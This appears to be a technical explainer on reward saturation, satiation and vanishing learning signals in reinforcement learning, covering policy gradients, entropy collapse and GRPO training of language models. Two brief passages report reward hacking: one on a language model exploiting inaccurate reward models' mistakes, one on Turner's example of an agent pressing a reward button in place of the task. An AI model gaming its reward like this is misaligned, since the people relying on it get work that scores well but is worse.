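# Reward saturation and satiation in trained AI agents

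## Reward, learning signal and the different things called saturation

Reward saturation occurs in reinforcement learning when better behaviour brings an agent little or no further reward, or when rewards are so uniformly high that they provide little learning signal. Satiation is a related condition in which the reward for an outcome falls because the agent has already had enough of it. Both tend to appear when an agent is close to its target. In practice, it matters whether the weakening reward only stalls training or produces an agent that stops short of the target when it acts.

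Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots and language models. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

### An agent in a corridor

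In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. At each step it can move left, move right or stand still. It receives a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, the goal, and 0 at every other step. The attempt ends when it reaches the goal. One complete attempt is called an episode, and a rollout is an attempt that the trainer samples to learn from.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It is usually a neural network, and θ stands for all of the network's adjustable weights. For each state s, the policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to every action a. An agent with an untrained network might move right from cell 3 about a third of the time.

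What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, from the start. One step back adds two steps to the walk and lowers the return to 0.9⁶, about 0.53. Discounting therefore makes the faster route better. Murphy shows the extremes on a similar one-dimensional grid. At γ = 0, only the last step to the goal has any value, so the agent has nothing to guide it from further away. At γ = 1, a step in the wrong direction doesn't lower the return, because the agent can still reach the goal later for the same reward, so an agent that lingers in cell 3 is still acting optimally.

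The value of a state is the return to expect from it if the agent keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[G(t) | the agent is in s at time t]

A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy from then on. The advantage of an action is the gap between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the agent moves left or right with equal probability in cell 3 and always moves right everywhere else. Moving right from cell 3 is then worth 0.9, moving left is worth about 0.61, and the cell has a value of about 0.76. The advantage is therefore roughly +0.14 for moving right and −0.14 for moving left.

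Policy-gradient methods turn these numbers into changes of the weights. Leaving aside the sum over the steps of an episode, the update is

θ ← θ + η · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes action a more probable in state s, and η is the learning rate, a small step size. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, uses the raw return as the multiplier instead, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a negative return likewise makes the action less likely. The rule doesn't require a formula for the corridor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the gradient depends on the weights only through the log probability of the policy, which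 is why the method also works with physical robots, black-box simulators and reward models built from human preferences.

The multiplier can be an advantage instead of a return because adding the same number to the return of every action in a state does not change the average update. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the agent's own choices is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Murphy uses this result to justify subtracting V(s) as a baseline, which makes the updates less noisy. The result also means that if every action in a state has the same return, whether 0 or 1, the average update from that state is zero.

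So the reward can stay the same while the learning signal shrinks. The learning signal is the part of the reward that changes the weights, and it consists of differences. If the agent in cell 3 becomes 99% likely to move right and everything else stays the same, it still collects its reward of 1 at the goal, but the advantage of moving right falls from 0.14 to about 0.002.

### Four meanings of saturation

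Researchers and engineers use "saturation", or a word close to it, for four different things, and they call for different remedies.

A reward function can become nearly or completely flat near its maximum. Consider a version of the corridor in which every walk lasts ten steps, reaching the goal no longer ends the walk, and the agent receives a single reward at the end of 1 − (d/5)², where d is its distance from cell 5. Finishing in cell 1 rather than cell 0 adds 0.36 to the reward, but finishing in cell 5 rather than cell 4 adds only 0.04. That small difference makes the last stretch hard to learn, though the best policy still goes all the way because cell 5 earns the most. If the reward is instead capped so that cells 3, 4 and 5 all earn 1, an agent that finishes in cell 3 already earns the maximum, and further training on that reward will give it no reason to continue.

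The learning signal can also vanish without any change in the reward function. With the original reward, γ = 1 and a generous time limit, a trainer might compare eight walks with one another, as group-based training of language models does with eight answers to one prompt. If seven walks reach the goal and one does not, the average reward is 0.875, so each success is 0.125 above average and the failure is 0.875 below. If all eight succeed, every difference from the average is zero. The reward function would still score a failure lower than a success, but the policy no longer produces failures. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward saturation" only for this case, in which every response in a group earns the same maximum reward. The paper notes that eight failures would also provide no learning signal.

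These two conditions often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them. As Yang and colleagues observe, a check that marks answers only right or wrong does not distinguish between solutions once they all pass. In the corridor, setting γ back to 0.9 would give shorter successful walks higher scores. That would restore some signal among eight successful walks that differed in length, but not among eight identical ones.

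Satiation is different again, because the reward for the same outcome changes. For example, the corridor might have food in cell 5, and the agent a hunger level that starts at 1 and halves with every meal. If each meal's reward equals the agent's hunger just before eating, the first three meals earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If hunger rises again between visits, so does the reward. The corridor and the food stay the same, but the reward depends on how far an internal need is from its set point, the state in which it counts as fully met. The learning signal doesn't have to fade, because eating when hungry still earns more than eating when full. A policy that takes the hunger level as an input can learn from this difference when to walk to the food and when to stay away.

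The word "satiation" comes from psychology. *Reward Satiation*, an entry in the research classification of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes a change in the incentive value of a reinforcer as an organism consumes or experiences it. NIMH's broader entry, *Reward Responsiveness*, lists anticipation of a reward, then the initial response to it, then satiation, which is the response to receiving it repeatedly.

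Benchmarks, the fixed tests on which people compare finished systems, can also saturate, even when no agent is learning. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed on it. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores have not approached a ceiling, they call this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined.

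Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute their index as exp(−R²), so that 1 means no measurable difference. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n items as if it had only √n. Suppose five laboratories try their corridor agents on 400 walks each, and the best agent reaches the goal in 99% of them and the fifth in 97%. The standard error is about 0.044, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.81, which they label high. The index measures only how close the top scores are, not whether the agents have mastered the task, so it would also be high if all five agents failed on nearly every walk.

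A saturated benchmark is weak evidence about how an agent's training is going. Benchmark scores compare different systems and do not normally enter the training update. The learning signal comes from comparing attempts by a single policy, so an agent can score 99% on an easy test while training on harder corridors still produces large advantages. But when developers train and test on the same kind of problem, the benchmark is likely to stop separating systems at about the same time as the learning signal runs out.

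### Training stalls and behavioural stalls

A training stall occurs when the policy stops improving over many episodes even though training continues. A behavioural stall occurs within a single episode, when the agent stops, hovers or loops short of its target. Either kind of stall can occur without the other.

Once the corridor agent walks straight to the goal every time, the updates shrink to nothing and training stalls. This does no harm here, since the agent still reaches the goal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes the same situation in language models. When the probability of a correct answer to a problem is close to 1, all the sampled answers are likely to be correct, so the policy gradient vanishes and training stalls. The model still answers that problem correctly but learns nothing more from it, which matters if the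 model is still weak on other problems.

The capped reward can lead to the opposite result. Training may run smoothly and the average return may climb to its maximum of 1, but the finished agent may stand in cell 3 or pace between cells 3 and 4. The flat reward allows this behavioural stall but doesn't guarantee it, because cell 5 earns as much as cell 3 and a policy that learned early to keep moving right might continue to do so.

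The trainer can't distinguish these cases from a chart of average reward, because both agents average a reward of 1 and both curves are flat. The trainer has to look at where the walks end.

### Reward in training and behaviour in use

In Murphy's general scheme, the policy turns the agent's internal state into an action, and a separate learning algorithm uses the rewards to change the policy's weights. Developers usually stop that algorithm before they deploy an agent, and from then on there is normally no reward. For most trained agents, then, having had enough reward does not explain what the agent in cell 3 does. It walks to cell 5, or fails to, because of weights that earlier rewards shaped. Some agents, however, keep learning after deployment, and others receive a reward, or something like the hunger level, as part of what they observe.

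"Motivation" in such an agent means a disposition to act, with no implication of feeling. An agent is motivated to reach the goal if its weights make it likely to head there from different starting cells and after a push in the wrong direction. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) warns that "reward" suggests pleasure in everyday English, and proposes "cognition-updater" as a more literal name for what reward does inside a network.

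Turner's essay goes further and disputes the usual textbook statement that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. Turner would call the agent a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred getting reward without the task, for example by pressing a button in the corridor, to doing the task without reward. He argues that training does not have to produce such an agent, because it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal cell is the only red one, a policy that heads for red earns exactly as much as a policy that heads for reward, but the two could behave differently in deployment.

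Turner argues from how the updates work rather than from an experiment, and he limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of their surroundings. He accepts that some algorithms provably converge on the reward-maximising policy if they try every action often enough. That condition is easy to meet in six cells, because an agent that explores freely will eventually press the button, and the update will make it press again. Turner replies that agents in the real world cannot explore so thoroughly, and that trainers should keep the button out of reach early on.

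A reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that his claim fails even within the limits he sets, because meta-learning trains a network to keep learning while it acts. If such a network reads rewards as they arrive and adapts to them, reward affects its behaviour directly as well as through changes to its weights, and a reward that fades during use could change what the network does next.

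## Why learning slows as an agent nears its maximum reward

In cell 3 of the corridor, the advantage of moving right nearly vanished once the agent almost always moved right. For a policy with only two actions, we can calculate how quickly the learning signal fades and how long the last few percentage points of success take to learn.

### A policy with two actions

Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and the policy has a single weight θ. The policy chooses the rewarded action with probability

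p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The expected reward is then simply p, and its gradient is the slope of the sigmoid curve:

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99.

The policy-gradient update gives the same result and shows which attempts the signal comes from. With the expected reward p as the baseline, a success has an advantage of 1 − p, and the derivative of its log probability is also 1 − p. Successes occur with probability p, so they contribute p(1 − p)² to the average update. By the same reasoning, failures contribute p²(1 − p). The total is p(1 − p), and the failures' share of it is p. So at p = 0.99, 99% of the average update comes from the 1% of attempts that fail.

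Near the ceiling, progress slows even more than the gradient does, because θ moves slowly and a given change in θ also adds less to p. Each effect contributes a factor of p(1 − p), so with learning rate η one update raises p by about η·p²(1 − p)². Once the remaining error ε = 1 − p is small, each update reduces it by about η·ε², and after t updates it is roughly 1/(ηt). The numbers below are for η = 0.1 and a start at p = 0.5.

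| Success probability p | Gradient p(1 − p) | Updates needed to reach p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | about 130 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 1,080 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | about 10,100 |

Near the ceiling, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as many updates as the one before.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) that the 1/t rate holds for any policy that has a separate weight for each action in each state and uses the softmax function to turn those weights into probabilities. For a one-step task with K actions that start out equally likely, the gap to the best possible reward after t updates is at most 5K²/t. For large t, the gap is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. In the two-action example, the gap therefore lies between 1/(6t)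 and 20/t. The proofs assume that the trainer knows the exact gradient, so noisy samples can't be the cause of the slowdown. They don't cover neural networks, which share weights between states.

Mei and colleagues found that one way around this limit is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward. The policy then converges exponentially fast, but to a slightly worse target. With a bonus weight of 0.2, the two-action policy would settle at p = 0.993 and keep failing on 0.7% of attempts.

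### Prediction errors when the reward is expected

Many agents learn values as well as, or instead of, a policy. In the most common method, the agent compares its estimate of a state's value with what happened next:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the next state and δ is the prediction error. The agent then adds a fraction α of the error to V(s). In cell 4 of the corridor, a step to the right earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the error is 1 − V(4). If the estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the errors on successive walks are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. By the fifty-first walk the error is about 0.005.

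A larger reward doesn't prevent this slowdown, because the error depends on how far the reward differs from what the agent expected. If the reward at the goal is 100 instead of 1, the error starts at 100 and still shrinks by 10% per walk as the estimate approaches 100. If the trainer raised the reward to 101 once the estimate had reached about 100, the next error would be about 1, the same as the first error when the reward was 1.

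When the reward is random, only the average error goes to zero. If a goal gives a reward of 1 on 80% of visits and 0 otherwise, the agent's estimate settles at about 0.8, and individual errors of about +0.2 and −0.8 continue indefinitely.

When prediction errors vanish, the agent stops learning new values but keeps walking, because the network retains the values it has already learned. Moving right from cell 4 is still worth 1 and moving left is worth 0.81, so an agent that picks the action with the higher value continues to the goal. A small error doesn't show that the agent has found the best policy. An agent that paces forever between cells 0 and 1 correctly predicts a reward of 0, so its errors are also zero. Algorithms that train a policy and a value estimate together often use the prediction error, δ, to estimate the advantage, so their policy updates shrink as the errors do.

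### Reward variance under the current policy

For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for models that write whole answers. For a prompt x,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · M · SD(x)^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), M measures how strongly the weights can affect the network's outputs, and SD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to x. When the rewards are identical, the average update is zero, as in the corridor. When they are nearly identical, the bound keeps the average update close to zero, whether the rewards are high or low. The gradient can also fall faster than the bound does. In the two-action example, it falls as the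 square of the standard deviation.

The low-reward case was common in older language models. Razin and colleagues examined a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets and found that in three of them, for many prompts, the model's answers were all about equally bad. On NarrativeQA, which asks free-form questions about passages of text, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning later changed its average reward. For supervised training on reference answers, the correlation was 0.05.

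That alone doesn't prove that small gradients were the cause, because the model may never have sampled a good answer. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built small classification tasks in which they could calculate the exact gradient over every possible label. They first trained a network to spread its guesses over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label. When the rewarded label was not one of those the network had learned to guess, reinforcement learning couldn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with the exact gradient. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum on the same examples.

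On NarrativeQA, raising the learning rate didn't help, and neither did sampling more randomly or adding a bonus for randomness. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so prompts that produce very small updates still contribute little compared with the others. A short phase of supervised training beforehand raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. The models were small (GPT-2 and T5-base), and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

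*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to reward models, the networks that score outputs in training from human feedback. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. But a reward model that scores three typical answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no learning signal. The paper proves that as the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

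The experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, which the researchers put on a common scale so that their variances could be compared. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement. One of the reward models used for training was a compressed version of this judge that preserved all of its rankings, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Training with the compressed judge was significantly slower than with less accurate models, even when the researchers measured progress by the judge's own standard. After one pass through the data, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a measure that combined variance and accuracy.

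These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the advantage of a high-variance reward model was largest early in training. Variance determines how fast the policy changes, but those changes are useful only if the reward model is also accurate. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell, because the language model learned to exploit their mistakes.

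The variance in reward depends on both the reward model and the policy. Razin and colleagues showed that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. A reward model that is effective early in training can therefore become ineffective later, once the policy writes only answers that the reward model scores alike.

### Plateaus below the ceiling

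The gradient p(1 − p) is symmetrical, so a policy that succeeds 1% of the time has the same gradient, 0.0099, as one that succeeds 99% of the time. In the earlier example, the 1% policy would need about 1,080 updates to reach 50%. Slow learning near 99% is harmless if the remaining failures don't matter, but near 1% the agent has barely begun to learn.

Learning can also plateau just below the maximum reward. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice between three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best action after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to escape the plateau. For most of that time, average reward would stay nearly flat at about 0.9, which a trainer who didn't know that 1.0 was possible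 could easily mistake for the maximum.

Skills that share a network can produce plateaus as well. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied this in a simple setting with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different correct action. One weight is common to both situations, so an update that makes the first action more likely in one also makes it more likely in the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates in the two situations, the first changes at the rate

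2·J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the agent's own progress on that skill, and the second is interference from the other skill. With J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, the sum is about −0.006, so the weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves at a rate of about 0.10. Interference fades as the stronger skill approaches its ceiling, because its gradient vanishes. By then the weaker skill may be close to zero, where its gradient is tiny. The total reward stays near 1 out of a possible 2 until the weaker skill recovers.

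In simulations that began with low success rates, 20% of runs hit a plateau where progress fell to 0.00001 or less per unit of training time. With eight skills, the agent tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the last. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers trained the policy on examples of correct actions, because the gradient for each skill is then proportional to 1 − J instead of J(1 − J) and is largest when the agent performs worst. Using a separate network for each skill or training on data from random actions also removed the problem.

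Schaul and colleagues suggested that interference might explain plateaus in Atari games, where an agent has to learn several skills at once, but they did not demonstrate this. They also noted that many complex agents learn without visible plateaus. Where the skills are known, they recommended checking for interference by tracking each skill separately to see whether it stalls while another improves, then starts improving again later.

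A language model can get close to the maximum reward on its training problems while it still has much to learn. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems* (title shortened) describes an experiment in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 2,147 maths problems that it already answered correctly on at least 121 of 128 attempts. Its average score on five maths benchmarks went from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training it instead on the same number of problems that it solved about half the time raised the average to 44.0%.

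### Loss of randomness in the policy

As a policy improves, it usually becomes less random, and so it tries fewer alternatives. Researchers measure this randomness by entropy:

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

For the two-action policy, entropy is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. Some loss of entropy is part of learning, since a policy that always takes the right action has zero entropy. The loss becomes a problem if the policy settles on a mediocre strategy before trying a better one.

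*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out an approximation for how one small update changes entropy:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a | s), A(s, a))

The covariance is positive when the policy already favours the actions with high advantages. The update then makes those actions even likelier, and entropy falls. In the two-action example, the covariance is p(1 − p)·log(p/(1 − p)), which is +0.20 at p = 0.9 and −0.20 at p = 0.1. Entropy therefore rises while the agent is discovering the better action and falls once the agent prefers that action. According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that the covariance stayed positive throughout language-model training with four common algorithms. The drops in entropy compound because each update uses samples from an already narrower policy.

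Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple law to the relation between reward R and entropy:

R = b − a·e^H

Here a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, reward is 0.26 at an entropy of 1, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.60 at zero. At zero entropy the policy has no randomness left, and under the law its reward can't rise above b − a, so it would stop at 0.60 even though the maximum reward is 1.

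*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a more general version of Cui's law from a model in which training shifts probability towards better strategies. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as an automatic check of a maths answer.) This version replaces e^H with e^(H/κ), where κ describes how densely strategies cluster near the best reward, and Cui's law is the case κ = 1. In numerical checks, the slopes came within 2.6% of the prediction. But these checks concern entropy over whole strategies, and trainers usually measure entropy over tokens. In one case in the paper, strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27, so a trainer who measured only token entropy would have concluded that the policy was becoming more varied.

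*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested the covariance formula on trained models by comparing its predictions with the measured changes between 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula correctly predicted the direction of change in 42 pairs and explained about 94% of the variation in the size of the change. The test left out failed runs, so it offers little evidence about training that breaks down.

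Whether low entropy itself causes a plateau is less certain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes conflicting results. Some researchers try to prevent entropy from collapsing, while others deliberately minimise it and still see better performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that greater entropy collapse went along with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely. This is a problem even when the score doesn't suffer. The law of Cui and colleagues describes how reward and entropy move together in ordinary training, which doesn't imply that forcing entropy back up will increase reward.

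### Performance against computing power

Developers see the combined effect of all this when they plot performance against the computing power spent on training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such plots with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the pass rate the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the pass rate has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 0.30 and approaches 0.60, with B = 1. It reaches 0.45 at C_mid, 0.50 at twice that amount, 0.54 at four times and 0.57 at eight times. With B = 1, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/C, much like the error of the two-action policy. The curve is a fit to the average over many problems of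 different difficulty, so the resemblance doesn't mean that one result follows from the other.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and measured pass rates on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training. In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. The measured results closely followed the prediction.

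The plateau level A was well below 1 and depended on the training method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The problems and the reward were the same, so the model had earlier plateaued below the most it could earn. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates, also changed A considerably. Other common adjustments, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its plateau.

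An average pass rate of 0.61 also doesn't show how often the model solves each problem. If it solved 61% of problems every time and the rest never, p(1 − p) would be zero for every problem and training would stop. If it solved each problem 61% of the time, the gradient would be close to its maximum. The trainer can tell these cases apart only by measuring the variance of the reward separately for each prompt.

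A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), raises doubts about how early anyone can predict the plateau. It compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Both fitted the observed range almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Extrapolation was reliable up to twice the computing power in maths but varied more in coding and planning. According to the paper, the bend towards a plateau usually appears only with far more computing power than most training runs have. The logarithmic curve must eventually fail, because it would predict a pass rate above 100%. But over the range that most developers can observe, a good fit to the S-shaped curve is weak evidence for the value of A, since a curve with no plateau fits equally well.

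## Language-model training when every sampled answer is correct

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the most widely used methods for training reasoning models. It trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt, so when all of them are correct, the comparison provides no training signal.

### How GRPO turns scores into advantages

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024. Earlier methods usually trained a second network to estimate values and used its estimates as the baseline. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead. For each prompt, training works as follows:

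1. The model writes G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. The trainer divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantage.
5. The trainer applies that advantage to every token of the answer, so the whole text becomes more likely or less likely.

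In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Most versions also limit how much one update can change a token's probability. Many add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from.

With seven right answers out of eight, the differences from the mean are +0.125 and −0.875, as they were for the eight corridor walks. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.331 gives each right answer an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out, a right answer's advantage depends only on the mix of right and wrong answers in the group, and equals the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. A wrong answer's advantage is minus the square root of the ratio of right answers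 to wrong ones.

| Right and wrong answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 and 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 and 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 and 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 and 8 | none | 0 |

In a saturated group, where all eight answers are right, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to zero in this case. Other implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which also makes the advantage zero.

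The division in step 4 makes the average learning signal fade more slowly as the success rate p approaches 1. Without it, the average gradient for a prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), as in the two-action example. With it, the gradient is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p) when groups are large, so at p = 0.99 the factor is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. Within a single group, however, the signal drops abruptly to zero when every answer is right. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 when four answers are right, 5.3 when seven are right and 0 when all eight are. When p is close to 1, most groups therefore contribute nothing, and the occasional group with one failure contributes a large update.

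Saturated groups can still affect training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that if the trainer uses a KL penalty, it is the only term that acts on such a group, and it pulls the model back towards the reference model. Saturated groups also make the overall gradient smaller. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) notes that the trainer averages the update over every answer in the batch, including those with an advantage of zero. If half the answers have zero advantage, the gradient is half as large as it would be without them. When Zhai and Wang cut the share of zero-advantage answers from about 40% to 28%, the measured size of the gradient rose by a factor of 1.16, close to the 1.2 expected from this averaging.

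### How often groups saturate

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that all G answers are right is p to the power G.

| Success rate p | All 8 right | All 16 right | All 64 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.002% | almost never |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups of sampled answers are less likely to be all correct, but a model with a 99% chance of answering correctly still has to write about 100 answers for each wrong one, whatever the group size.

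The same thing happens when every answer in a group is wrong. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right (p = 0.05), 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Early in training on hard problems, all-wrong groups can be more common than all-correct ones. Zhai and Wang sampled 100 groups from a language-model agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. All eight attempts failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14, and the other 61 groups were mixed.

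All-correct groups become more common as the model improves. In *LEEPS*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one version of their method on a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of all-correct groups rose from 6.3% over the first 50 training steps to 21.9% over the last 50.

An average success rate can hide a lot of saturation. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The model was right 82.6% of the time. If every question had that success rate, only about 5% of groups of 16 answers would be all correct. But the model answered 2,455 questions correctly on all 128 attempts, and another 2,147 on 121 to 127 of them, so it could learn little from more than 60% of the questions.

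Training is more likely to stall completely on a small set of prompts, since there may be no prompt whose sampled answers receive different rewards. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, GRPO made no progress with 30 prompts and began learning only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect the cause was groups of answers that all received the same reward, but this is unconfirmed because they did not report how many such groups there were.

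### Stalled or saturated?

A trainer who sees the average reward flatten has to decide whether to stop, change the data or change the reward. Inconsistent terminology makes this harder, because sources use different names for groups in which every answer is correct. Yang and colleagues call such a group "saturated". Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide to training on one or a few GPUs, uses "collapse" for any unanimous group. He keeps "saturation" for a run in which groups still vary but the average reward is close to a ceiling.

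Verma advises stopping a saturated run, because the model has learned what it can from the task, and changing the reward in a collapsed run, where the model could still improve but the reward no longer provides a useful training signal. To tell the two apart, he recommends logging the zero-variance fraction, the share of groups in which every answer has the same score. He diagnoses collapse if most groups have zero variance.

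This test works poorly when the average of a right-or-wrong reward is near its maximum. If a model averages 95% on its training prompts, about 66% of groups of eight will be all correct on average if the failures are spread evenly over the prompts, and more if they are not. A run that has reached its ceiling will therefore also have a high zero-variance fraction, and would be classified as collapsed under this test.

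Two other numbers on Verma's list are more useful here, the share of groups in which every answer is correct and the share in which every answer is wrong. If most groups are all wrong, the problems are too hard for the current model. If most are all correct, the model has little left to learn from these problems under this reward, but it may still do badly on harder ones. The model that averaged 82.6% on the MATH training questions scored only 24.0% on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The trainer needs to test the model on problems outside the training set before deciding whether to stop.

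Verma also describes nearly making the opposite mistake. He was training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, and he almost ended the run because about 70% of the steps had a reward and a loss of exactly zero. In those steps every answer was wrong, but the batches with both right and wrong answers had an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning from them. The loss can also mislead in the other direction, because a KL penalty can keep it changing after the reward has stopped contributing anything.

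### Discarding or avoiding saturated groups

The simplest remedy is to discard saturated groups. DAPO, a training method that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, drops every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This ends the dilution, but the model has to generate answers that are never used for training. If a share s of groups is unanimous, the trainer has to sample 1/(1 − s) times as many groups. With groups of eight, that is about three times as many for prompts with a success rate of 0.95 and about thirteen times as many at 0.99.

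Liang and colleagues tried to avoid this with LEEPS, a method that predicts which prompts will produce mixed groups. LEEPS draws a large pool of candidate prompts and divides it in two. One part contains prompts whose most recent group was mixed. LEEPS samples these with a weight of a(1 − a), where a is the share of right answers in that group, so a prompt with four right answers out of eight has a weight of 0.25 and one with seven has 0.11.

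The other part contains prompts that the model has never tried and prompts whose last group was unanimous. For these, LEEPS looks up the most similar prompts that have recent results, measuring similarity by the network's internal activations. It then estimates a success rate â from those results and computes a score:

score = (1 − 2·|â − 0.5|) / √(n + 1)

Here n is the number of times the trainer has already used the prompt. An untried prompt with an estimate of 0.5 scores 1, and one with an estimate of 0.9 scores 0.2. LEEPS selects the highest-scoring prompts and adjusts the balance between the two parts, aiming for about 90% of the selected groups to be mixed. It keeps prompts with unanimous groups in the pool because a problem the model always fails now may become useful later.

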